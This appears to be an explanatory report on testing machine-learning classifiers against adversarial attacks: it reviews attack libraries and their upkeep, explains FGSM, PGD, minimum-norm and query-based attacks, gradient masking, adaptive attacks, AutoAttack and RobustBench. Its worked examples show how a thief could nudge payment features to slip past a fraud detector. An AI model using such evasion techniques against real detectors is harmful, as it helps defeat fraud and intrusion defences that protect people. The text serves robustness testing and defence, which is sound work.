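With CleverHans, a tester usually fixes the budget and measures accuracy. In *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) considered distance the most comparable measure of robustness. For each input, they look for the smallest change that produces an adversarial example, as in Cavallaro and De Cristofaro's formula, then average the sizes of these changes over many inputs. The tester chooses how to measure distance. A larger average means an attacker has to change inputs more.

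CleverHans and Foolbox can run the same attack and return different kinds of result. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in a direction computed from the gradient. In CleverHans, the user chooses the length of the step. The original Foolbox version searched for the shortest step that worked, so the user didn't have to choose one.

Rauber and colleagues concede that finding the smallest change that fools a model is close to impossible in practice. Each attack finds some change that works, but a smaller one may exist, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. They advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change found for each input. If three attacks fool the model on one picture with changes of 0.11, 0.08 and 0.05, the value recorded for that picture is 0.05. An average can still hide a few inputs that fail after a tiny change, so it makes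 sense to look at the whole spread.

Foolbox covers only evasion, but it lets the tester choose what counts as success, for example that the right class drops out of the model's five likeliest answers. One kind of wrapper combines the predictions of one model with the gradients of another, so the tester can use a gradient-based attack on a model that has no gradients. The attacks fall into three groups according to whether they need gradients, scores or only the final decision. Some in the last group simply blur a picture or lower its contrast, and a model that fails those may also have trouble with pictures from an ordinary bad camera.

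The developers later rewrote the library as Foolbox 3, which runs natively in the PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX frameworks. It is much faster than earlier versions, according to *Foolbox*, the project's page on PyPI, Python's public package index. The example on that page runs one attack at eight budgets from 0 to 1 and records which inputs the attack succeeded on at each, so a tester can plot robust accuracy against budget from a single run.

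### TextAttack

Small numerical changes make little sense for text, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a toolkit that brings together attacks from more than 15 papers on language processing. It builds each attack from four parts, which are easiest to see with a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative:

- The goal function defines success. Here, the classifier must label a positive review as negative.
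- The transformation proposes changes, such as replacing a word with one of similar meaning.
- The constraints reject bad proposals, for instance those that change a word's part of speech or move the sentence too far from its original meaning.
- The search method decides which proposals to try and in what order. A simple one ranks the words by how much the classifier's score drops without them, then replaces the most important first.

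A fixed combination of the four parts is called a recipe, and most recipes reproduce a published attack. Because the parts are interchangeable, a researcher can replace only the search method and find out whether the new one is better.

Constraints matter because an attack can raise its success rate by changing what a sentence means. If they allow "delightful" to become "dreadful", the classifier will change its answer, and the new answer will be correct. The project's documentation warns that comparing recipes with different constraints can be misleading, according to SourcePulse's *TextAttack by QData*, a profile of the code repository. Reports of a TextAttack success rate should include the constraints used and preferably some of the altered sentences for a person to read.

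### Counterfit, Armory and SecML

Microsoft built Counterfit for its own red team, the staff who attack the company's systems to test them, and released it in May 2021. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021) compares it to Metasploit, a tool for conventional penetration tests. Like Metasploit, Counterfit lets the user choose a target and an attack from a list by typing commands at a terminal, then logs the results.

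Counterfit is mostly a layer on top of other libraries. Microsoft's *Counterfit*, the project's documentation, lists 19 attacks on text, 13 on tabular data and several dozen on images, some of which only crop a picture or add an emoji to it. The sample script uses HopSkipJump to attack a built-in practice target, a credit card fraud model, in a few lines. This convenience means the user may not notice when an attack doesn't fit the data. For example, the list for tabular data includes spatial transformation, which shifts and rotates pictures.

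Armory is a test bed for running the same evaluation repeatedly under controlled conditions, and it uses ART for many of its attacks. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, describes Armory as used mostly in security and defence. The chapter names MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, as the developer, but the code repositories it links to belong to Two Six Labs, a contractor.

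SecML was developed by the University of Cagliari and Pluribus One, an Italian company. It includes evasion and poisoning attacks and works with scikit-learn and, through an optional component, PyTorch. It is designed largely for plotting how a model's performance falls as an attack gets stronger.

### Which projects are still alive?

| Tool | Threats | Data | Frameworks | Latest release | Last known activity | Archived? |
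|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference | Images, tables, text, audio, video | TensorFlow 2, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, GPy | 1.20.1, July 2025 | Push, 12 December 2025 | Not as of December 2025 |
| Foolbox | Evasion | Mainly images | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | 3.3.4, first half of 2024 | Push, 3 December 2025 | Not as of December 2025 |
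| CleverHans | Evasion | Mainly images | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX | 4.0.0, 2021 | Commit, about two years before January 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| TextAttack | Evasion | Text | PyTorch, TensorFlow, Hugging Face | 0.3.10, as of May 2024 | Commit, about July 2025 | Not as of July 2025 |
| Counterfit | Evasion, extraction, inference | Images, tables, text | Depends on the target | 1.1.0 | Push, 4 October 2023 | No notice as of April 2026 |
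| Armory | Evasion, poisoning | Images, tables, text, audio, video | TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch | Unconfirmed | Reviewed as active, September 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| SecML | Evasion, poisoning | Images, tables | scikit-learn, PyTorch | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

A commit is a saved change to the code, and a push uploads changes to the shared repository. Owners who have finished with a project can archive it, which makes the repository read-only. Many don't, so a project can be abandoned without being archived.

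Counterfit appears to be unmaintained. Its last push was in October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data about open-source projects. The documentation still lists Python 3.8 as a requirement and support for running directly on Windows and macOS as in progress.

CleverHans is in a similar state. Snyk, a software security company, rated its maintenance inactive in January 2025, when its last release was three years old, although the project's introduction describes it as "under continual development". The University of Toronto laboratory that looks after the library tested it with Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, according to SourcePulse's *cleverhans by cleverhans-lab*.

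Ecosyste.ms counted no commits and no new issues for Foolbox in the year to June 2026, despite a push in December 2025. The push may have gone to a side branch that was never merged into the main code. People still use the library, which had nearly 14,000 downloads in a month, though automated systems make many such downloads.

Sources disagree most about whether ART is still maintained. Cankurt describes it as under active development. Beam's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a page that scores projects by their momentum, labelled it "dying" in May 2026. A month later OpenTrain AI, a directory of research code, called it "recently updated". The two labels conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on roughly the same dates. OpenTrain AI gives the last push as 12 December 2025, 180 days before its check. After six months without a push, a website could call a project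 either recently updated or dying, depending on its threshold.

ART's releases have slowed markedly. releasealert.dev counts 67 releases, on average about five weeks apart, but version 1.20.1 was still the newest eleven months after it came out. The slowdown has also left users without a fix for a critical flaw in how one of ART's components loads model files, which affects versions up to and including 1.20.1. ART is still the best maintained of the libraries here that cover more than one threat, but the others are poorly maintained.

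IBM wrote ART and published the code under its own name on GitHub, then handed the project to the Linux Foundation's AI branch, now called LF AI & Data, in July 2020. The repository now belongs to an account named Trusted-AI, which LF AI Foundation's *Trusted-AI* describes as a home for the foundation's projects. OpenTrain AI still gives the old IBM address, which Ecosyste.ms records as the repository's previous name.

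Attacks in an unmaintained library remain valid because they are mathematical methods, and Papernot and colleagues advise using the old version for comparison with an older benchmark. However, an old library may not work with newer software. Foolbox's developers list PyTorch 1.10.1 among the versions they test with and say only that they expect newer ones to work. An unmaintained library also lacks recent attacks, and a model that withstands the attacks of 2021 may not withstand later ones. ART's 1.19.0 release added two evasion attacks, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0*, and the next release added support for recent versions of YOLO, a family of object-detection models.

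Upgrading a testing library can remove attacks. ART 1.20.0 dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, an older framework, along with any attacks that existed only for those two (NewReleases, *ART 1.20.0*). A bank that repeats last year's test after an upgrade should check that it is still running the same attacks.

### The AI Exchange's ratings

OWASP's AI Exchange reviews five open-source tools for predictive models: ART, Armory, Foolbox, TextAttack and DeepSec, an academic library for deep learning. It leaves out CleverHans, Counterfit and SecML, and covers tools for language models separately. The assessment, dated September 2024, rates each tool on four criteria using public information such as repositories and documentation.

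| Criterion | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | More than 3,000 GitHub stars | 1,000 to 3,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Community support | More than 100 contributors, replies within 3 days | 50 to 100 contributors, replies in 3 to 14 days | Fewer than 50 contributors, replies after 14 days |
| Scalability | Proven in large companies, several frameworks | Moderate, few frameworks | Small-scale research |
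| Integration | Broad compatibility | Limited compatibility, narrow use | Little or none, research only |

By the star counts in the reviews, ART (about 4,900) and TextAttack (about 3,700) are in the top band for popularity, Foolbox (about 2,800) is in the middle, and Armory (about 176) and DeepSec (209) are in the lowest. Community support is harder to rate because it combines number of contributors and response time, which can conflict. ART rates high for having over 100 contributors but medium for response time, because OWASP says its team typically answers within a week.

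Star counts are a poor sign of whether a project is maintained, because few people remove their star when a project becomes inactive. By June 2026 Foolbox had 2,966 stars, 34 short of the top band, although nobody had committed code for a year. More seriously, none of the four criteria measures the quality of the attacks. A library could score high on all four even if its attacks were so poorly implemented that every model passed, which is the problem CleverHans was meant to solve.

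The reviews also contain a table of threats for each tool, and some entries are doubtful. OWASP says TextAttack tests for model poisoning during development, but PyPI's *TextAttack* describes a framework for adversarial attacks, data augmentation and model training. The reviewers say ART doesn't offer prevention, although Nicolae and colleagues document its adversarial training and input cleaning. They also list MXNet among ART's frameworks, which was correct in 2024 but no longer is. They leave training data poisoning unticked for ART, so a bank that chose its tools from this table would conclude that ART can't run the poisoning test the bank needs.

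## How is a model tested against evasion?

A testing library supplies the attacks, but the tester must decide what the attacker may do and how to count the results. The tester usually writes down the threat model, chooses a norm and a perturbation budget, records the clean accuracy, runs several attacks, and then reports the robust accuracy.

### Threat model, norm and budget

The attacker's goal determines which inputs belong in the test. A thief wants the bank's model to classify a fraudulent payment as legitimate, so the test should use fraudulent payments and exclude attacks that make honest payments look suspicious. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) makes the same point about malware detectors, whose owners may not care whether someone can make a harmless program look malicious.

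According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm, and query the model. The paper also rejects computing time as a defence, because a model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

The norm determines how to measure the size of a change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the budgets below as the customary ones for two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger pictures in a thousand classes).

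| Norm | What it measures | CIFAR-10 budget | ImageNet budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any one number | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 | The Euclidean (straight-line) length of the change | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ1 | The sum of the absolute changes | 12 | 40 |
| ℓ0 | How many numbers change | No standard | No standard |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by about 3% of its range. A model that withstands changes this small to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot, so the choice of norm matters.

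The budgets are mostly set by convention. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and found that 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking as the ℓ2 budget varied. Plotting robust accuracy over a range of budgets, preferably including one from the threat model, is therefore safer than using just one.

Before attacking, the tester records the clean accuracy on the same inputs, since robust accuracy can't exceed it. If a defended model rejects inputs that look suspicious, the tester also needs to count how many unaltered inputs it rejects.

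### The fast gradient sign method

During training, the algorithm adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss L. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here y is the correct label. The attacker wants the model to predict a wrong class, but the predicted class changes abruptly as the input changes. A neural network's loss changes gradually, so the attacker can use its slope to choose how to change the input.

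Carlini and colleagues explain that finding the exact maximum is usually intractable. Every practical attack therefore only approximates it, so the robust accuracy measured in a test is an upper limit on the model's accuracy on those inputs against the best possible attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, simplified the problem by treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then

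L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under the ℓ∞ norm, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. The best δᵢ is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where gᵢ is negative. Together these choices make up the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack is cheap because it needs only one gradient per input.

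Suppose a fraud detector multiplies four features by the weights 2, −1, 3 and 1, adds the results and a constant, and flags a payment if the score is above zero. A fraudulent payment scores 0.6. The thief can change each feature by at most 0.1, so they lower the first, third and fourth features by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1. The score falls by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, to −0.1, so the payment passes. No other change within the limit lowers the score further, because the method is exact for a linear model.

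Random noise of the same size would rarely change the model's decision. If a coin toss decided whether each feature went up or down by 0.1, only one of the sixteen possible combinations would change it.

The attack gets stronger as the number of features grows. If a model has n features and an average absolute weight of m, the attack moves the score by εmn, although no single feature changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

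*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this. The networks it examined were significantly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The fast gradient sign method often works on neural networks anyway, but it takes a single long step based on an estimate that gets less accurate with distance. Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only attack in a test.

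### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one long one. After each step the attacker recomputes the gradient, and if a step has left the allowed region, they move to the nearest point inside it. This correction is the projection. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

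xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Under the ℓ∞ norm, projecting just means clipping each number. If a pixel started at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and a step takes it to 0.54, the projection puts it back to 0.53. The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss, which falls as the loss rises.

On the four-feature detector, the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so PGD ends at the same point as the single step. On a neural network, the extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

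The outcome also depends on where the search starts, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Testers usually start from a random point near the original input, and may restart several times and keep any attack that succeeds. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of a handful of images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones.

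A short attack can miss inputs that a longer one would cause the model to misclassify. On one network for handwritten digits, accuracy under attack was 93.2% after 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds on more inputs, the original run was too short.

The choice of library can matter more than the number of steps. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise a comparison of 102 attacks, each scored by how close it came to the best combined result of all 102. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with the AdvLib library and 26% with ART. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function.

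### Minimum-perturbation attacks

PGD keeps its changes to the input within a fixed budget. A minimum-perturbation (or minimum-norm) attack instead searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and Foolbox measures the size of that change.

For a linear classifier, the Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary can be calculated exactly by dividing the input's score by the length of the weight vector. For the fraud detector, that length is √(2² + 1² + 3² + 1²) = √15, so the distance is 0.6/√15, or about 0.155. To reach the boundary, the thief changes each feature in proportion to its weight, by −0.08, +0.04, −0.12 and −0.04. This brings the score to zero, and any further change in the same direction makes it negative.

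Which of the two changes is smaller depends on the norm. The earlier attack, which moved every feature by 0.1, was larger by Euclidean length, at 0.2. But the shorter change moves the third feature by 0.12, which exceeds the budget of 0.1 per feature.

DeepFool applies the same geometry to neural networks. It treats the network as linear around the current input, steps towards the nearest boundary with another class, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead minimises the size of the change to the input plus a weighted penalty that stays positive until the model is wrong. The attack also searches for a good value for the penalty's weight. Papernot and colleagues describe it as powerful but often much slower than other attacks.

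These attacks give the tester a distance for every input, and the tester can use those distances to plot robust accuracy at every budget. If four inputs fail at distances of 0.05, 0.08, 0.2 and 0.3, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.1 and 25% at 0.25. With PGD, the tester normally has to rerun the attack at each budget.

Current work combines several such attacks. Scionis and colleagues built sets of minimum-norm attacks for three computing budgets, from 4,000 to 12,000 passes through the model, and tested them on 13 models they had not used to choose the attacks. They compared these sets with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that many researchers use as a standard test. At the largest budget, their sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞.

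The margins were often small, and each attack was scored against the best result from the study's own pool of attacks. A stronger attack from outside the pool would lower all the scores. The comparison with AutoAttack is also somewhat indirect, because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and its curve had to be estimated from ten points.

### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can't see the gradients may still estimate them from the model's scores. If the attacker raises the third feature of a payment by 0.01 and the score goes up by 0.03, that feature's weight must be 3. ZOO, one of the attacks in ART, estimates gradients this way and then uses them to alter the input. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, so estimating a single gradient by changing them one at a time takes thousands of queries. SPSA, another score-based attack, needs fewer because it changes all the numbers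 at once in random directions.

Score-based attacks can fail for reasons that have little to do with a model's robustness. The score from a set of decision trees stays the same until a feature crosses some threshold, so a tiny change usually reveals nothing. This may be why ZOO changed none of the predictions of a tree-based network intrusion detector in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026). Other attacks changed most of that detector's predictions.

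Label-only attacks, such as HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, need only the predicted class. The Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, such as a picture of something else. It then moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the model wrong. According to Rauber and colleagues, the changes it finds are as small as those from the best gradient-based attacks. However, it needs many queries, and Carlini and colleagues say that more than 100,000 is not unusual for a black-box attack.

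The owner can slow this down by limiting how often each user may query the model. OWASP's *Threats through use*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, recommends such limits but notes that they don't stop attacks that need few queries.

One way to test a model is to craft adversarial examples against a substitute model and try them on the target. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to make the substitute as similar to the target as possible, ideally with the same training data, and to pick examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence, since those are more likely to work on the target. Examples that fool several substitutes at once also transfer better.

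The choice of substitute model can determine the result. Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD against their hardened CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With full access to the network, the attack reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when they made the adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the hardened network, and 86.0% when they made them on a copy with ordinary training. A tester who used only the ordinarily trained copy would have found almost nothing wrong.

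### Reporting the result

Suppose a tester runs two attacks at the same budget on 1,000 inputs. The model classifies 940 of them correctly before any attack. It still classifies 610 of those 940 correctly under attack A, 580 under attack B and 540 under both.

The robust accuracy is 54%, because a real attacker can try both attacks on every input and needs only one to work. Reporting only the result for B, the stronger attack, would give 58% and miss the 40 inputs that only A can break. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result across attacks for each input before averaging.

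As in the ART session, the attack success rate depends on which inputs it covers. It is 400 out of 940, or 42.6%, for inputs the model originally classified correctly. The formula from Cinà and colleagues divides by all 1,000 inputs and also counts the 60 that were wrong before the attack as successes, which makes the rate 46%.

Robust accuracy is also subject to sampling error. With 1,000 inputs, a robust accuracy of 54% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so a one-point improvement over last year's model, measured on fresh inputs, may be due to chance.

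Averaging over attacks is misleading, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Silva and colleagues' tool, AURORA, rates models from 0 to 100. It gave their intrusion detector 65 ("robust") when it averaged over all the suitable attacks, including the ZOO attack, which had achieved nothing. The rating fell to 13 ("not robust") when AURORA used the most effective attack for each goal.

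Rauber and colleagues ask testers to state which library version, attacks, settings and inputs they used, what counted as success and how they measured distance.

### When a small change is the wrong limit

Keeping the norm of a change small is a reasonable way to ensure that a photograph still shows the same thing. The norm is an imperfect measure even for photographs, because a slight rotation changes many pixels a lot without changing what the picture shows.

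It works much less well elsewhere. Replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a spammer can rewrite a whole message and still advertise the same product. Altered malware has to run and do its harm, but the size of the change hardly matters. Carlini and colleagues add that a malware author can't always edit a detector's features directly and has to build a working program that produces the desired features, which may be difficult.

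Some fields in a payment record are categories, so there is no small step from one type of shop to another. Amounts and hours use different units, and the tester's choice of scaling determines how large a change in one is equivalent to a given change in the other. Fields may also depend on one another, or the thief may be unable to change them.

Silva and colleagues tested an intrusion detector that uses four features, two of which, the protocol and the connection state, are categorical. Each possible value of these two features has its own column, which holds 1 if the record has that value and 0 otherwise. An unconstrained HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8% of the detector's predictions on 1,000 records, but it put numbers as high as 247,739 into those columns. When the researchers corrected the records after the attack, by rounding values that should be whole numbers and keeping one category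 per field, the figure fell to 42.9%.

The detector was still vulnerable to A2PM, an attack suited to tabular data, which cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3%. A2PM took less than a fifth of a second, while HopSkipJump needed more than three minutes. A tester who had used only image attacks and discarded the invalid records would have missed the detector's main weakness.

The 11.3% may still be too pessimistic, because the rules check the format of a record, not whether the intrusion would still work. For example, an intruder who switches to another protocol may no longer be able to carry out the attack. Silva and colleagues suggest adding dependencies between features.

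Repairing records at the end of an attack, as Silva and colleagues did, can make a successful attack fail. After the repair, the intrusion detector put some records from targeted attacks in a class the attacker hadn't chosen. Keeping records valid at every step, as Zeng and colleagues did in their loan experiment, takes more work but is more informative.

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded attacks match real threats imperfectly, but argue that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. That is plausible for images but doubtful for tabular data, since Zeng and colleagues' attack on online card payments almost stopped working when it could change only the fields a thief controls. So if a model scores poorly in a norm-bounded test, the bank should revisit its threat model before it pays for a defence.

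### Adversarial training

The first countermeasure that OWASP recommends under ML01 is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces. The attack has to run repeatedly throughout training, because examples that fooled the model earlier may not fool it after its parameters change.

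In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, giving equal weight to clean inputs and to examples made with the fast gradient sign method. The network's error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. In one comparison, the error rate on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

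Part of that success came from testing with the same attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained on single-step examples learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. They trained on PGD examples instead, which considerably reduced accuracy on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network scored 45.8% under their strongest PGD attack.

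Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If the ordinary network gets every attacked input wrong, the hardened network makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 15% of the inputs. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally expensive, so a bank would need to redo it with its own costs for missed frauds and declined customers. The 2017 figures also describe one network on one set of pictures, so they show that there can be a trade-off but not how large it would be for a fraud detector today.

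Training against attacks also takes more computing time. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps for every training step on CIFAR-10, which means about eight gradient calculations instead of one. The network has to be large enough as well. When they trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every input.

OWASP warns in the AI Exchange that adversarial training requires a lot of extra computation, scales poorly to complex models, can cause overfitting and may not protect against new attacks. OWASP doesn't list the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs, which a bank's customers would notice first.

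Adversarial training is still standard in research. All 30 models that Scionis and colleagues evaluated in 2026 had been trained this way, nearly all against a single norm. The training protects mainly against the kind of change it includes. A bank that trained its fraud detector on impossible payments would therefore lose accuracy on unaltered payments to stop attacks that no thief could carry out.

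## When can a good robustness score be trusted?

In the previous section's example, the tester measured a robust accuracy of 54% on 1,000 inputs. The 460 failures are certain, because the tester has an input that demonstrates each one. The other 540 results are provisional, because a better search might have found adversarial examples for some of them. Further attacks can only add failures, so 54% is an upper limit, and the true robust accuracy could be much lower.

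### Gradient masking

The four-feature fraud detector from the previous section has weights of 2, −1, 3 and 1 and gives a fraudulent payment a score of 0.6. If the bank starts rounding every feature to the nearest 0.05 before scoring, a tiny change to a feature usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to step in and leaves the payment unchanged, and the tester records that the model withstood the attack.

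The thief's earlier attack still works, though. Moving each feature by 0.1 shifts its rounded value by two steps, so the score falls by 0.7, as before, and the payment passes. The rounding has caused gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks like the tester's fail even though adversarial examples exist. Gradient masking matters even if real attackers never compute a gradient, because they can find the same examples through a substitute model or by trial and error.

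In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences whose design causes masking. They sorted the causes into three kinds and found a way around each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step like rounding. The tester runs the defence as it is to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if the awkward step were a smooth one that does roughly the same thing. For the fraud detector, that means ignoring the rounding, which gives back the four weights and the successful attack.
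- Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the input or the network at random on every run. One run gives a misleading gradient, so the tester averages over many.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence processes the input in a long loop, which acts like an extremely deep network. The tester searches only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, and so avoids computing a gradient through it.

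They then tried these methods on nine defences accepted by the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose designers all claimed that they withstood white-box attacks. They left out defences with mathematical proofs, kept to the budgets the designers had chosen for each defence, and ran up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent where necessary.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of these, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last, which the researchers count as only partly broken. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

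### Adaptive attacks

Researchers responded by testing new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no papers on defences did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the better tests had produced better defences.

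Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, taking only one where several relied on the same idea. For each, they read the paper and the code, wrote down why the defence might still fail, and built an attack around that guess. All thirteen were much weaker than claimed, and most were no more robust than the undefended model. When the researchers sent their findings to the designers, twelve of the thirteen teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other never replied.

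Nearly all of these defences had already survived some sort of adaptive attack. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how to break their own. Others had attacked only part of their system, or had maximised a quantity that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded. For example, an attack on a classifier with a built-in detector might maximise the sum of two terms, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector. A very large first term can then raise the sum even though the detector still catches the input.

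Some designers combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed the benefits of both. Several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because a weak attack produces weak training examples.

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with simple, well-known techniques, though no single technique would have broken them all. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", which is a problem for a company without specialists to design them. The defences were chosen for variety, so the result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail.

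### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the nearest thing to an automatic test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced it, combines four attacks:

1. APGD-CE is Auto-PGD with the usual training loss, cross-entropy. It starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.
2. APGD-DLR is the same attack with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
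3. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack is a black-box attack that changes random square patches of a picture and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so masking doesn't stop it.

The second loss deals with a common accidental form of masking. Suppose a model gives three classes the raw scores 9, 5 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all three scores by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but the model becomes so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. The difference of logits ratio is

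DLR = −(score of the correct class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In this example, the formula gives −(9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. It needs at least three classes, so a tester can't apply it to a fraud model with only two.

All other settings are the same for every model, dataset and norm. This works because the four attacks fail for different reasons. On some models one of them does very badly, but in the original experiments at least one always worked well. According to *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 defended models and gave a lower robust accuracy than the models' designers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

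*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small run that shows how the attacks build on one another. It tests a hardened CIFAR-10 network on 50 pictures, 46 of which the network classifies correctly. APGD-CE fools the network on 19 of the 46. APGD-DLR then runs only on the remaining 27 and fools it on one more, so robust accuracy is 26 out of 50, or 52%. Ordinary PGD from the Foolbox library had left robust accuracy at 58%. The full AutoAttack gives 59.53% on the whole test set, so the 50-picture result is only a rough estimate.

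### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its package page lists these leaders:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
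| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

CIFAR-100 has tiny images like those in CIFAR-10, but sorted into 100 classes. A WideResNet is a convolutional network, the long-established design for images, with unusually wide layers. Swin-L is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate.

The newest models on the page date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same network first for the first row. That ranking is in some doubt because *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% for a network that the package page ranks second with 73.10%.

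Defences have improved, but slowly. A late 2020 edition of RobustBench listed a top robust accuracy of 65.87% for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. Published defences near the bottom of the same list had more than 90% clean accuracy but robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.26% and 0.00%.

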